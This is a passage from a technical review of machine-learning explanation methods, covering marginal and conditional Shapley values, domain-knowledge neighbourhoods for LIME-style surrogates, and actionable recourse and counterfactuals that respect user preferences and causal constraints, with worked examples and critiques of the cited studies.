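Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version depends on the purpose. An applicant who wants to know why a particular model rejected her needs attributions that are true to the model, so she should use the marginal version. A biologist who wants to know which genes affect a disease cares about the model only as a summary of the data, and should use the conditional version.

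They tested the first use by training a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. To test the second use, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of those 40 genes than the marginal ranking did.

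The result of the loan test was almost guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the score by exactly its marginal attribution. The test also changes each feature on its own, even where a real applicant couldn't. The gene test is more informative, but the advantage over the marginal version may be partly due to the model. Chen and colleagues used a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. When they switched to an elastic net, which spreads the coefficients, and so the credit, across the group, the marginal version worked better than before.

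More importantly, every model in these tests was linear, so the tests can't address Frye and colleagues' main objection, which concerns how complicated models behave on unrealistic inputs. Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal version to anyone who wants an accurate account of a neural network, yet its attributions may rest largely on predictions for inputs unlike any in the training data. Their proposal settles which version to use for which question, but not how to get a reliable answer about a complicated model.

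A regulator may want to know both whether a model uses ethnicity and whether its scores carry information about ethnicity. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) avoids having to choose between the two versions by splitting each value into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features. Simply printing both versions would also help. In the insurance example, a reader who saw 0.5 and 0 next to 0.3 and 0.2 could tell that insurance matters only through its link with ownership.

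Conditional attributions also depend on which columns the user includes. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit although the model did not use it, and the other features became relatively less important. In the insurance example, deleting the unused column would raise the credit for ownership from 0.3 to 0.5.

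According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), most recent work and the most common software packages use the marginal version, but *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses the conditional one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) matches the marginal version to debugging and the conditional one to measuring predictive importance, much as Chen and colleagues did. It also describes a compromise that computes the marginal quantity using only realistic fill-ins.

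### Estimating the conditional distribution

Sampling rows from a table gives marginal fill-ins. Conditional fill-ins have to be estimated, because the data may include nobody who is exactly 32 and earns exactly $50,000. Errors in the estimate lead to errors in the explanation. If a small sample suggested that 80% of insured applicants own their homes, instead of 90%, the attributions would be 0.35 and 0.15 instead of 0.3 and 0.2, even though the model had not changed.

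The simplest estimators use data from similar people. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) finds the k nearest cases, measuring distance only on the kept features, and copies their values for the removed ones. The software package in *shapr* (2025) includes a smoother version from Aas and colleagues, which weights every training case by its similarity to the applicant and typically keeps the most similar cases until they account for 95% of the total weight. Both methods work less well when S contains many features, because few people resemble the applicant in all of them.

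Another approach estimates the conditional average by regression instead of sampling. This works because the conditional average is the guess at the model's output with the lowest expected squared error, given the kept features. We train a regression to predict the model's output from age and income alone, and its prediction for our applicant estimates v({age, income}). Frye and colleagues trained one network to do this for every S, and compared it with a generative model that samples the removed features. On MNIST, the squared error was 0.0121 for the network, 0.0257 for the generative model and 0.0448 for marginal fill-ins. The network also needed about a tenth as many calls to the model being explained. However, it has to be retrained for each new model, whereas the generative model works for any model of the same data.

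Training a separate regression for each S is usually more accurate, but a dataset with 14 features has over 16,000 such sets. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) reduces the computation with TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of training data and new rows as input and predicts the missing column in a single pass, so it needs no further training for each set.

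The table below compares some of their results with those of earlier methods. The score is the average squared gap between the model's full prediction and the estimate of v(S), so lower is better. It can't reach zero, because the kept features don't determine the prediction.

| Fill-in method | Abalone (7 features) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Adult (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
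| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| TabPFN, separate for each set | 1.136 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

The abalone measurements are strongly correlated (0.89 on average), and marginal sampling does much worse on them than any method in the table that accounts for this dependence. The result shows that marginal and conditional attributions can differ greatly. It doesn't make marginal attributions wrong, since they estimate a different quantity.

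TabPFN is the best current choice when the model being explained is smooth, as the abalone and diabetes models are. On a version of the abalone data with eight features, it beat the previous best score by about 3% and took 4 minutes instead of roughly 12 hours, although it ran on a GPU and the older method did not.

For models built from decision trees, whose predictions change in steps, TabPFN does less well than Olsen and Christensen suggest. They describe it as only slightly worse than tree-based regression, which is fair for the Adult data. There it took three days instead of 35, and a version with one pass instead of eight took about 11 hours for almost the same score. On the wine data, however, its score was nearly twice that of random forests, and an earlier version scored 0.144, practically the same as ignoring the dependence between features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating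 Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), from which the datasets and models come, had already recommended a regression that resembles the model being explained.

The true conditional values are unknown for real data, so researchers use this score instead. In simulations, it correlates strongly with the error in the attributions, but it doesn't give an applicant a margin of error for her own attributions. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops statistical inference for a conditional measure, but that measure summarises a feature's importance across the whole population.

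### Random neighbours in LIME

Surrogate models involve the same choice. LIME, which Ribeiro and co-authors introduced in 2016, explains a prediction by creating artificial inputs near the original one and running the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to nearer inputs. The formula's coefficients are the attribution.

A method that varies each feature separately ignores the links between them. In the insurance example, independent draws would produce a mismatch between ownership and insurance in half of the artificial inputs, compared with 10% of real applicants. The formula would then largely describe how the model behaves for unusual people. With more features, some combinations can be impossible, such as a boat whose minimum speed over three hours is higher than its median speed.

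In *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by building domain knowledge into the neighbourhood. They used LORE, a relative of LIME that fits a small decision tree and reads rules off it, because its software, unlike LIME's, accepts a custom neighbourhood generator.

### Neighbourhoods built from domain knowledge

The first case was a random forest that predicted the level of COVID-19 in 52 Spanish provinces from infections and travel in the preceding weeks. Sudden jumps between the lowest and highest levels are rare, so the custom generator used a table of transition probabilities to move from one week's level to the next. The second case was a random forest that classified three-hour stretches of fishing voyages into six types of movement, such as trawling or lying at anchor, with 98% accuracy. Its generator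 had a hard constraint that kept the speed statistics in the right order, and a soft preference for changing the features that distinguished the predicted class from the others. This preference is close to a prior on feature importance.

Experts chose the structure of this knowledge, but much of its content came from the training data. A Bayesian network supplied the transition probabilities, and decision trees selected the features to change.

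Cappuccio and colleagues used each generator to create neighbourhoods of 2,000 inputs. They measured the average distance from the original input and compared the distribution of the neighbourhood with that of the training data, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the energy distance. Lower values are better for all three measures.

| Source of neighbours | Vessels: distance | Vessels: energy | Vessels: MMD | COVID: energy | COVID: MMD |
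|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 119.14 | 111.90 | 0.0178 | 0.38 | 0.0052 |
| Nearest real cases | 9.66 | 5.09 | – | 0.00 | – |
| LORE's genetic search | 6.03 | 12.94 | 0.0575 | 3.22 | 0.0336 |
| Domain knowledge | 2.22 | 13.57 | 0.0399 | 1.75 | 0.0203 |
| Domain knowledge and genetic search | 1.27 | 15.02 | 0.0587 | 4.34 | 0.0391 |
| Code from a language model | 11.93 | 8.13 | 0.0083 | 2.02 | 0.0253 |

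Cappuccio and colleagues conclude that domain knowledge made the neighbourhoods more local and more like the training data. The distances on the vessel data support the first claim, but only the energy distance on that data supports the second. Random changes had a lower MMD than the custom generator on both datasets, and a lower energy distance on the COVID data.

This may reflect the measures more than the neighbours. A tight cluster around one trawler can't resemble a dataset that also contains anchored boats, so comparing it with all the training data penalises a generator for being local. Counting how many neighbours break a known rule would test realism more directly.

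For the last row of the table, the researchers described the constraints in words to a chatbot (ChatGPT for COVID, Gemini for vessels), which wrote the generator. On vessels, the neighbourhood this code generated was closer to the training data than any other artificial one, and the code ran in a twentieth of a second. The prompt included the observed ranges of several features. The researchers warn that somebody still has to check and debug such code, which many domain experts can't do.

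Cappuccio and colleagues report that the rules were often inadequate whichever generator they used, although they had expected better neighbours to lead to satisfactory explanations. One rule predicted an infection level only because two earlier weeks had not been at certain other levels. They call domain knowledge "necessary but insufficient" and blame the rule-extraction algorithm, which looks for the fewest conditions that separate the classes and ignores how the features are related.

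The experiment supports "insufficient" better than "necessary". The paper says that the custom and chatbot generators gave the most concise rules for COVID, but in its published example those rules have eight and ten conditions, while the rule from the nearest real cases has five. The reported tree sizes don't match the example either. The custom generator's tree reportedly has two leaves, but a two-leaf tree can only produce rules with one condition.

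On vessels, the custom generator's tree had 3 leaves and used 2 features, while the tree from random changes had 153 leaves and used all 9. A smaller tree is easier to read, but it may be small because the neighbourhood covers so little. The custom neighbours fell into only a few movement types, so the tree had little to separate. The generator also changed some features more often than others, and a tree can't split on a feature that hardly varies. The tree may therefore partly reflect the preference the researchers built into the generator, rather than the model's reasoning. They could check this by counting how often each tree agrees with the random forest on real voyages near the one it explains.

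## Knowledge about single features

A counterfactual can be close to our applicant and typical of the data but still useless to her, because it requires her to become younger or to change a credit ratio she has never heard of. Avoiding such advice requires knowledge about which features she can change and which she understands. A method can rule out getting younger for everyone, but applicants differ in which features they understand.

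### Action sets

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, describe what a person can change with an action set, A(x). It contains every change open to somebody with the features x, and the user builds it feature by feature:

- An immutable feature, such as age, allows only a change of zero.
- A one-directional feature can only rise or only fall. Somebody without a PhD can gain one, but nobody can lose one.
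- A bounded feature must stay within a range and may have to take whole values, so five credit cards can become three but not half a card.

The paper uses linear classifiers, which multiply the features by weights w, add a constant w₀ and approve anyone whose total is at least zero. The method searches A(x) for the minimum-cost action that leads to approval.

It does so with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each feature j that the applicant can change, the user lists the permitted changes a_j1, a_j2 and so on, each with a cost c_jk. A switch v_jk is 1 if the plan uses change k and 0 otherwise, and u_j is 1 if the feature stays as it is. The program is

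minimise Σ_j Σ_k c_jk v_jk

subject to Σ_j w_j a_j ≥ −(w₀ + Σ_j w_j x_j)

a_j = Σ_k a_jk v_jk and u_j + Σ_k v_jk = 1 for each changeable feature

The first constraint requires the changes to make up the applicant's shortfall. The sum on the right includes the features she can't change. The second constraint converts the switches into an amount of change, and the third allows one choice per feature. In the experiments, the solver took less than 0.1 seconds per person.

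Ustun and colleagues measure costs in percentiles of the population, so that dollars and months become comparable. For audits, the cost of a plan is the largest percentile shift in any one feature. A plan that moves income from the 40th to the 60th percentile and balance from the 30th to the 35th costs 0.20. For advice, they add up a logarithmic cost across features, which makes the same shift cost more near the top. Moving from the 90th percentile to the 95th halves the share of people above you and costs 0.69, while moving from the 50th to the 55th costs 0.11. Both measures assume by default that a given percentile shift is equally hard for every feature, although an expert can adjust this.

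Solving the program once gives one plan. To get more, the method adds a constraint that rules out changing the same combination of features and solves again, until it has enough plans or no solution remains. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list a flipset. In one example, a person refused credit would have been approved with a latest payment of $790 instead of nothing, or with a payment of $515 and a zero balance in two of the last six months instead of one. Each plan is sufficient if nothing else changes, but a person who follows one while unknowingly changing a feature that the list leaves out may be refused again.

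### Proving that no action works

Suppose a model gives one point for a savings account (x1) and one for a guarantor (x2), takes off two points if the applicant has ever defaulted (x3), and approves anyone with at least two points:

x1 + x2 − 2·x3 ≥ 2

All three features are 0 or 1. An applicant who once defaulted and has neither a savings account nor a guarantor scores −2, so she needs four more points. Since x3 is fixed at 1, a solution to the program must satisfy a1 + a2 ≥ 4, but neither a1 nor a2 can exceed 1. The highest score she can reach is therefore 0, and the program has no solution.

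An ordinary counterfactual search that returns nothing may have missed a solution. The integer program considers every action in the set and finds none that works, which proves that she has no recourse under this model. The refusal also depends on how the bank defined x3. If x3 recorded only defaults in the last two years, it would eventually become 0, and she could then reach two points by opening a savings account and finding a guarantor.

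Ustun and colleagues show that a linear classifier gives everybody recourse if people can change all of its features and it doesn't assign everyone to the same class. If features are bounded, a single immutable one can leave some people without recourse. If every feature were unbounded, one changeable feature would give everyone recourse, but some people might need an income of a million dollars to use it. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend loose bounds, which avoid false claims that recourse is impossible, and use the cost function to identify absurd plans.

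### What the credit audits found

The first of their three audits used records of 30,000 credit card customers with 16 features, of which people could change only their education and their spending and payment patterns. The researchers trained nine logistic regressions, varying the strength of a penalty that pushes weights to zero. The penalty had little effect on test error. Everyone had recourse when the penalty was weak, but as it grew stronger, some people lost it, and the median difficulty of recourse for the others rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The researchers reran the audit with different action sets and traced the loss of recourse to a feature that recorded whether the customer had ever defaulted.

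The second audit used ten features of 150,000 people. One model was trained on a sample of all ages, and another on the same sample without the 14,380 people under 35. Both approved 10% of applicants. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. The third audit covered 1,000 German borrowers. The cost of recourse differed between men and women with the same outcomes and similar predicted risk, although the model did not use gender.

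These results depend on the action sets, which the researchers wrote. In the second audit, they assumed that people could raise or lower every feature except their age and number of dependents. One change in the flipset for a 28-year-old therefore raised the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. This is absurd advice, but it accurately shows that the model rewards a late payment, which the bank would want to know. An action set that allowed the number of late payments only to decrease would have removed the bad advice but also hidden the model's fault.

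### Checking recourse for any model

The integer program proves infeasibility only for linear models. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) list every combination of feature values that a person can reach, called the reachable set, and run the model on each. If the model rejects them all, the person has no recourse. The procedure works for any model, and the same lists can be used for several models. However, it requires features with a limited number of values, so the researchers divided continuous features into ranges.

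Sometimes the model's error rate is enough to show that recourse exists. Suppose 100 people in a dataset repaid their loans, and 30 of them have feature values that our applicant could reach. A model that refused every point she could reach would wrongly refuse all 30. So a model that wrongly refuses fewer than 30% of those who repaid must approve at least one point she can reach.

The table shows their results for three credit datasets, as percentages of the people each model refused. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees. The last column shows how often the 2019 integer program, applied to the logistic regression, proposed an impossible action.

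| Dataset | No recourse, logistic regression | No recourse, XGBoost | No recourse, random forest | Impossible action proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
| german | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
| givemecredit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% | 40.7% |

The impossible actions arose because the program, as used there, enforced each feature's limits separately. It could, for example, add years of account history without adding years of age. When the only limits were simple ones, such as whole-number values and permitted directions of change, about 99% of refused applicants in the heloc data seemed to have recourse. Relying only on knowledge about single features, however accurate, can therefore make recourse look much more common than it is.

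These audits probably understate the problem, because they include only limits that apply to everyone, and some applicants, such as those who care for a relative, have further limits. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using such audits to find harmful models, but not to certify that a model is safe. Audits can also help a bank choose between models. On the heloc data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, but XGBoost left fewer people without recourse.

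### Attributions and actionable features

American lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons for refusing them. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, report that many lenders choose these reasons with attribution methods such as SHAP, and argue that this often produces "reasons without recourse". In their example, an XGBoost model refused a person for whom each of the four features with the largest SHAP scores either could not be changed or made no difference when changed. Changing either of two other features, monthly income or having multiple credit lines, could have led to approval.

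A smaller example of theirs shows why this happens. A model approves only people who are under 60 and have savings of at least $60,000, who make up 40 of the 160 people in the data, so the average prediction is 0.25. One refused applicant is over 60 and has less than $60,000 in savings. Knowing either of these facts is enough to reduce the average prediction to zero, so age and savings each get half of the reduction, a marginal Shapley value of −0.125. However, more savings would not change the decision, because she would still be over 60.

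Cheon and colleagues instead give each feature a responsiveness score, the share of permitted changes to it that lead to approval. Suppose a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one. The number of loans then scores 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1 if adding one always leads to approval, and age scores 0. Each score covers changes to only one feature, along with any automatic effects on others. In the earlier points example, an applicant who has never defaulted but lacks both a savings account and a guarantor would score 0 on each, although adding both would lead to approval.

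The scores also depend on the range of permitted changes. If our applicant needs to raise her income from $50,000 to $60,000 and it can rise to at most $100,000, the score is 0.80. With a limit of $1,000,000, it is 0.99, although the raise is no easier. Cheon and colleagues describe a score based only on indisputable limits as an upper bound on the true responsiveness, but additional limits can also raise the score. In their own example, the score for loans would rise from 2/3 to 1 if the 24-year-old could not stop at exactly one loan. A score of 0 is more dependable because additional limits can't make it positive.

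They note that the law has other purposes besides recourse. A list of reasons can also show that a protected characteristic affected the decision, or that the decision relied on a mistake in the applicant's record. A list restricted to responsive features hides the effect of age, just as a counterfactual that is not allowed to change age does. A lender could send two lists, one of features that affected the score and one of features worth changing.

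### Asking what each change would cost

A change that is easy for one person can be almost impossible for another with an identical record. In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022) describe a customer whom a bank might advise to spend less each month, even though the money pays for treatment of a recent illness. The record doesn't show the reason for the spending, so their method, PEAR, involves asking the customer.

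PEAR assumes that changing feature k from s_k to s′_k costs a person w_k·|s′_k − s_k|, with optional terms that let one feature affect the cost of changing another. It starts with a probability distribution over the weights w, based on people in general, and then repeats these steps:

1. Find a few plans, usually two to four, that would each lead to approval.
2. Ask the person which plan she prefers.
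3. Use Bayes' rule to make weights that fit her choice more probable.

Suppose our applicant could be approved by saving another $10,000 or by earning another $20,000 a year, and she prefers to save. If the weight w_b measures how hard it is for her to save $1,000, and w_i how hard it is to earn another $1,000 a year, her choice suggests that 10·w_b < 20·w_i, meaning that saving $1,000 is less than twice as hard for her as earning it. Since people sometimes choose carelessly, PEAR can treat weights that violate this inequality as less likely instead of impossible. It selects the options so that at least one plan is likely to suit her, whatever her preferences are. Her choice between such plans also reveals more about her preferences than a choice between similar ones would.

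De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR with simulated users on census and credit data. They measured regret, which is how much more effort a plan takes the user than her ideal plan, scaled so that 0 is the ideal plan and 1 is the plan chosen for average preferences. After ten questions on the census data, regret was about 0.09 when users chose from four options per question and made no errors, and 0.40 when they chose from two options and sometimes made errors. On the credit data, the figures were 0.15 and 0.45.

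The paper concludes that PEAR's plans cost at least 50% less than plans that ignore preferences, but this figure is based on regret, which measures only the avoidable part of the cost. If the ideal plan costs 100 and the average one 140, a regret of 0.45 means a cost of 118, which is 16% less than the average. In a more informative direct comparison with FARE, the search method that PEAR extends, PEAR's plans cost 49% less on the census data and 38% less on the credit data when answers were noisy. Even these reductions may be optimistic, because the simulated users' weights came from the same family of distributions that PEAR assumes.

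Every plan that PEAR offers should lead to approval, so the user's preferences affect only which of several true statements about the model she receives. But they make explanations harder to compare. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a sign of bias if a method recommends a higher salary to one of two similar applicants and a co-signer to the other. PEAR might do this because the applicants gave different answers about their preferences. An auditor would need a record of those answers to distinguish personal advice from discrimination.

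### KICE and unfamiliar features

A person may also be able to change a feature without knowing what it means. Jeyasothy and colleagues imagine a patient at risk of diabetes whose nearest counterfactual requires 0.5 g/L less blood sugar and 50 g more carbohydrate. If he thinks in terms of exercise and weight, he may prefer to hear that running 30 minutes longer and losing 2 kg would also change the prediction.

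Their method, KICE, starts with the set E of features that the user knows. It looks for a point e in the other class with the lowest value of

cost(e) = ‖x − e‖² + λ · Σ_{i∉E} (x_i − e_i)²

The first term is the squared distance from the input x. The second adds a penalty for changes to features the user doesn't know. This is the general formula given at the start, with a weighted sum as the aggregation function.

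Suppose the input is at (0, 0), the model's boundary is e1 + e2 = 2, and the user knows only feature 1. KICE minimises e1² + (1 + λ)·e2² along the boundary. At the minimum, e1 = (1 + λ)·e2, so e2 = 2/(2 + λ).

| λ | Counterfactual | Squared distance | Squared change in the unknown feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | (1.33, 0.67) | 2.22 | 0.44 |
| 4 | (1.67, 0.33) | 2.89 | 0.11 |
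| Very large | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |

The change in the unknown feature shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. With λ at 4, the user still has to change feature 2 by a third of a unit. If she changes only feature 1 because she doesn't understand feature 2, she ends up at (1.67, 0), short of the boundary. KICE's explanation therefore uses mostly features she knows, but she may still need to change the others to cross the boundary.

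KICE finds the point using only the model's predictions. It draws random points inside an ellipse around x. The ellipse is narrower in the directions of the unknown features, so that every point on its edge has the same cost. If none of the sampled points belongs to the other class, KICE searches successive layers around the ellipse until it finds one that does.

### How well KICE performed

Jeyasothy and colleagues compared KICE with a search that ignored E and one that could change only features in E. They averaged the results on the breast cancer data with λ set to 6.

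| Use of the knowledge | Squared distance | Squared change in unknown features | KICE's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.82 | 7.27 | 52.41 |
| Soft (KICE) | 10.74 | 1.25 | 18.24 |
| Strict | 22.42 | 0 | 22.42 |

Compared with the search that ignored the user's knowledge, KICE increased the squared distance by 22% and reduced the squared change in unknown features by 83%. The strict search made the squared distance about two and a half times as large and found no counterfactual for 11% of cases. The averages leave out those cases, which may also have been difficult for the other methods.

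KICE has the lowest cost on all three datasets, but cost is what it minimises, and a perfect search would always score at least as well as the other two methods. The result therefore shows that the algorithm works, not that its explanations are better. The researchers chose λ for each dataset "to observe interesting results". For the Boston housing data, they report a λ of 1, but the averages in their table match a λ of about 3.

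E came from the decision tree, not from users, so its features separate the classes well. The classifier probably relied on many of them too, which makes it easier to find a counterfactual that changes little else. A real patient's familiar features might influence the prediction much less, and the strict search would then fail more often. KICE would find more counterfactuals, but they would be further away or change more unfamiliar features.

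### Surrogates and priors on importance

KISM (Knowledge Integration in Surrogate Model), the surrogate method from the 2023 paper by Jeyasothy and colleagues, adds a similar term to the surrogate's objective function so that the surrogate favours features the user knows.

This is risky when features are correlated. Suppose the user knows feature x1 but not x2, and the model's score equals x2. In the inputs used to fit the surrogate, both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. We fit the linear surrogate b1·x1 + b2·x2 by minimising its average squared error plus λ·b2². (This is an illustration, not KISM's exact formula.) With λ at 0, the weights are correct, 0 and 1. With λ at 1, they are 0.76 and 0.16, so the surrogate gives most of the weight to a feature the model doesn't use, yet it still explains 87% of the variation in the model's score.

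If the fitting inputs varied the two features independently, a surrogate that used only x1 would explain none of the variation, and the user could tell from the poor fit that something was wrong. The user loses this warning when the neighbours are realistic, so knowledge about the data can make knowledge about features more misleading.

BayLIME, which Zhao and co-authors proposed in 2021, uses a different kind of feature knowledge, a prior belief about how important each feature is to the model. It turns LIME's linear formula into a Bayesian regression. With one standardised feature and n equally weighted samples, the estimated importance is

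(p·m + a·n·b) / (p + a·n)

where m is the importance expected beforehand, b the estimate from the samples, p the certainty of the prior and a the precision of each sample. If m is 0.5, b is 0.1, p is 100 and a is 1, then 100 samples give an importance of 0.30 and 900 samples give 0.14. The prior might come from another explanation method or from tests of the model.

The prior is partly meant to make repeated explanations of the same prediction more consistent, since LIME's random samples can give different answers each time. But a wrong prior also makes explanations more consistent. If the model ignores the feature, so that b is close to 0, 100 samples still give about 0.25 on every run. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that an explanation is accurate.

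This error is easier to correct than the one in the penalised surrogate, because anyone who can query the model can collect more samples, and with 9,900 samples the estimate falls to 0.005. Evidence can outweigh a prior in BayLIME because the prior expresses a belief, but additional queries to the model don't reduce the influence of the term for familiar features in KICE or KISM, which expresses a preference.

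### Rules that match a user's preferences

Users can also express preferences by ranking explanations. Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, explain a neural network with if-then rules. They replace the labels in the training data with the network's predictions and keep only rules that are correct for every training case they cover. Many such rules may cover the same case. The user ranks a few, and the method infers a score for all of them:

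score = Σ w_j + w_supp·support + w_conf·confirmation − w_comp·complexity

The first sum gives a rule credit for each feature the rule mentions. Support is the share of all cases that the rule covers correctly, confirmation is how much more often the rule's conditions hold inside the predicted class than outside it, and complexity is the rule's length relative to the maximum. A linear program then finds weights that reproduce the user's ranking and maximize the smallest gap between neighbouring rules.

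In the paper's worked example, a simulated user ranked 10 of the 15 rules for a benign tumour. The method then ranked all 15, and its top five were the same as the user's true top five, including two rules the user had not seen. The paper gives a correlation of 0.41 between the inferred and true rankings, but the printed rankings differ only by three swaps of neighbouring rules, which gives a correlation of 0.94.

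The method recovered the user's ranking better than it recovered her reasons for it. It gave confirmation a weight of 0.180, when the true weight was 0.003, and gave support and complexity no weight, although she valued both. Support and confirmation tend to rise together, so a ranking of ten rules could not separate their effects. The inferred weights can be used to sort these rules, but they would describe her preferences poorly.

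A rule can also score higher for mentioning a feature that doesn't matter to the model. One rule has conditions on cell shape, bare nuclei and mitoses, and the third requires mitoses to lie between 1 and 10. That is the feature's entire range, so the condition excludes nobody. It still raised the rule's score from 0.31 to 0.40 because the user liked rules about mitoses. Removing conditions that are always true would fix this case but not the general problem.

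*Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences* (2025) changes the wording of a rule as well as the choice of features. Its method, CoRIfEE-Pref, uses a graph that links specific values to broader concepts, and each user gives every concept a weight for familiarity. For the rule "PhD and more than 65 hours of work a week", a general reader might give "higher education" 0.9 and "overtime" 0.85, which averages 0.875. An expert might prefer the original terms, with weights of 0.7 and 0.9. The broader wording also covers people with a bachelor's degree, for whom the rule may be false. The suggested threshold keeps rules that are correct for at least 70% of the cases they cover, so a general reader may get a rule in familiar terms that has many exceptions.

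Both papers used simulated preferences, but real users can already set their own in the PyXAI library. Its documentation page *Preferences* describes how to give each feature a penalty or exclude it from explanations.

### Familiar terms or missing information

We can use the same knowledge to favour an explanation that agrees with it or one that complements it, as with the two loan surrogates at the start. Jeyasothy and colleagues suggest that agreement can increase the user's confidence in an explanation. KICE can produce complementary explanations if we penalise changes to known features instead. In the earlier example, with λ at 4, this moves the counterfactual from (1.67, 0.33) to (0.33, 1.67).

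The model gives both features the same weight, but one explanation changes feature 1 five times as much as feature 2, and the other does the reverse. Both are valid counterfactuals. The ratio of five comes entirely from λ, so neither explanation can be used to judge the relative importance of the features.

The setting of λ can also make the less influential feature look more important. Suppose the boundary is e1 + 3·e2 = 3, so that feature 2, which the user doesn't know, counts three times as much per unit as feature 1. Without the extra penalty, the nearest counterfactual is (0.3, 0.9), and the larger change is in the more influential feature. With λ at 4, it becomes (1.07, 0.64). For any λ above 2, a user who took the larger change as a sign of importance would choose the wrong feature.

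Suppose the decisive feature for our applicant is her credit utilisation, the share of her available credit that she is using. She knows about income and savings but not utilisation, so she might get advice from a method that favours familiar terms to save another $30,000, when paying off a small card balance would have been enough. She would understand the advice and have no reason to suspect that there was an easier way. Explaining utilisation in one sentence would help her more than avoiding the word.

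A doctor who already knows that cell size matters learns little from a rule about it, so complementary explanations favor features she hasn't considered. These may barely affect the model, but rewarding novelty can still add them to the explanation, just as rewarding familiarity added the empty condition about mitoses. With surrogates, checking how well the explanation imitates the model reduces this risk somewhat, though less when features vary together.

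Agreement with the user's knowledge seems the better choice when a person needs something to act on and several valid plans exist. For contesting a decision or debugging a model, unfamiliarity is a poor reason to leave a feature out. In either case, the method can run a second search that ignores what the user knows and report the difference. On the breast cancer data, this would have shown users that keeping strictly to familiar features made the squared distance about two and a half times as large. An applicant who learned of a similar increase could ask which unfamiliar feature would reduce the distance.

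## Knowledge about relations between features

A counterfactual can stay within the limits on every single feature and still describe an impossible future. Suppose our applicant, who is 32 and has a bachelor's degree, would get the loan if she had a master's. The nearest counterfactual is a 32-year-old woman with a master's, but our applicant will be about 34 by the time she earns one. The counterfactual passes a test for actionable features, because she can change her education, and a test for data density, because many 32-year-olds have a master's. It fails only a test that covers the relation between education and age. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2019) uses a similar example to show what earlier checks miss.

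### Three ways to state one relation

The weakest statement of the relation between age and education is covariation, which means that the two rise together in the data. A causal graph adds a direction, with an arrow from one feature to another if changing the first changes the second. In this example, the arrow runs from education to age. A structural equation also gives the size of the effect, such as one year of age for each year of study. A logical rule, such as "if education rises, age must rise", is a condition that every candidate either meets or breaks.

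The three statements can disagree about the same candidate:

| Change to the applicant | Covariation | Causal graph | Logical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's, still 32 | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Master's, aged 34 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No new degree, aged 34 | Breaks it | Fits | Fits |
| Master's, six months older | Fits | Breaks it | Fits |

People grow older whether or not they earn a degree, so a method that enforces covariation wrongly rejects the third candidate. The rule accepts a master's degree after six months because it doesn't specify any amounts. The causal graph gives the right answer in all four rows, but someone must supply both the arrow and the equation.

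### Penalising a broken causal relation

Mahajan and colleagues keep the prediction term of the usual counterfactual loss but replace the distance term. A feature with no known causes keeps its ordinary distance. For a feature v with known causes, the new term is

Dist( x′_v , f(x′_causes) )

where x′ is the counterfactual and f is the structural equation, which predicts v from the counterfactual values of its causes. If the search raises education, the term is lowest when age takes the value that the new education predicts.

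The term ignores the person's original value, so it can favor changing a feature in the wrong direction. Suppose the equation predicts an age of 38 for people with a bachelor's degree and 40 for people with a master's. For a man of 50 who gains a master's, the term is lowest at 40, so it favors lowering his age by ten years instead of raising it by two. A separate penalty, −min(0, x′_v − x_v), can discourage this. It is zero if age rises, and it increases with every year that age falls. But if the two terms have equal weight and use absolute distances, their sum is the same for every age from 40 to 50 and higher for the correct answer of 52.

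Few people know the exact equation, so the paper also tests a version that needs only the direction of each effect. It fits a straight line between two features and forces the slope to have the right sign. A third version needs no stated constraint, because people label some generated counterfactuals as feasible or infeasible and the generator learns from the labels. It can also learn limits that apply to one person, such as family ties that make it hard to move to another city.

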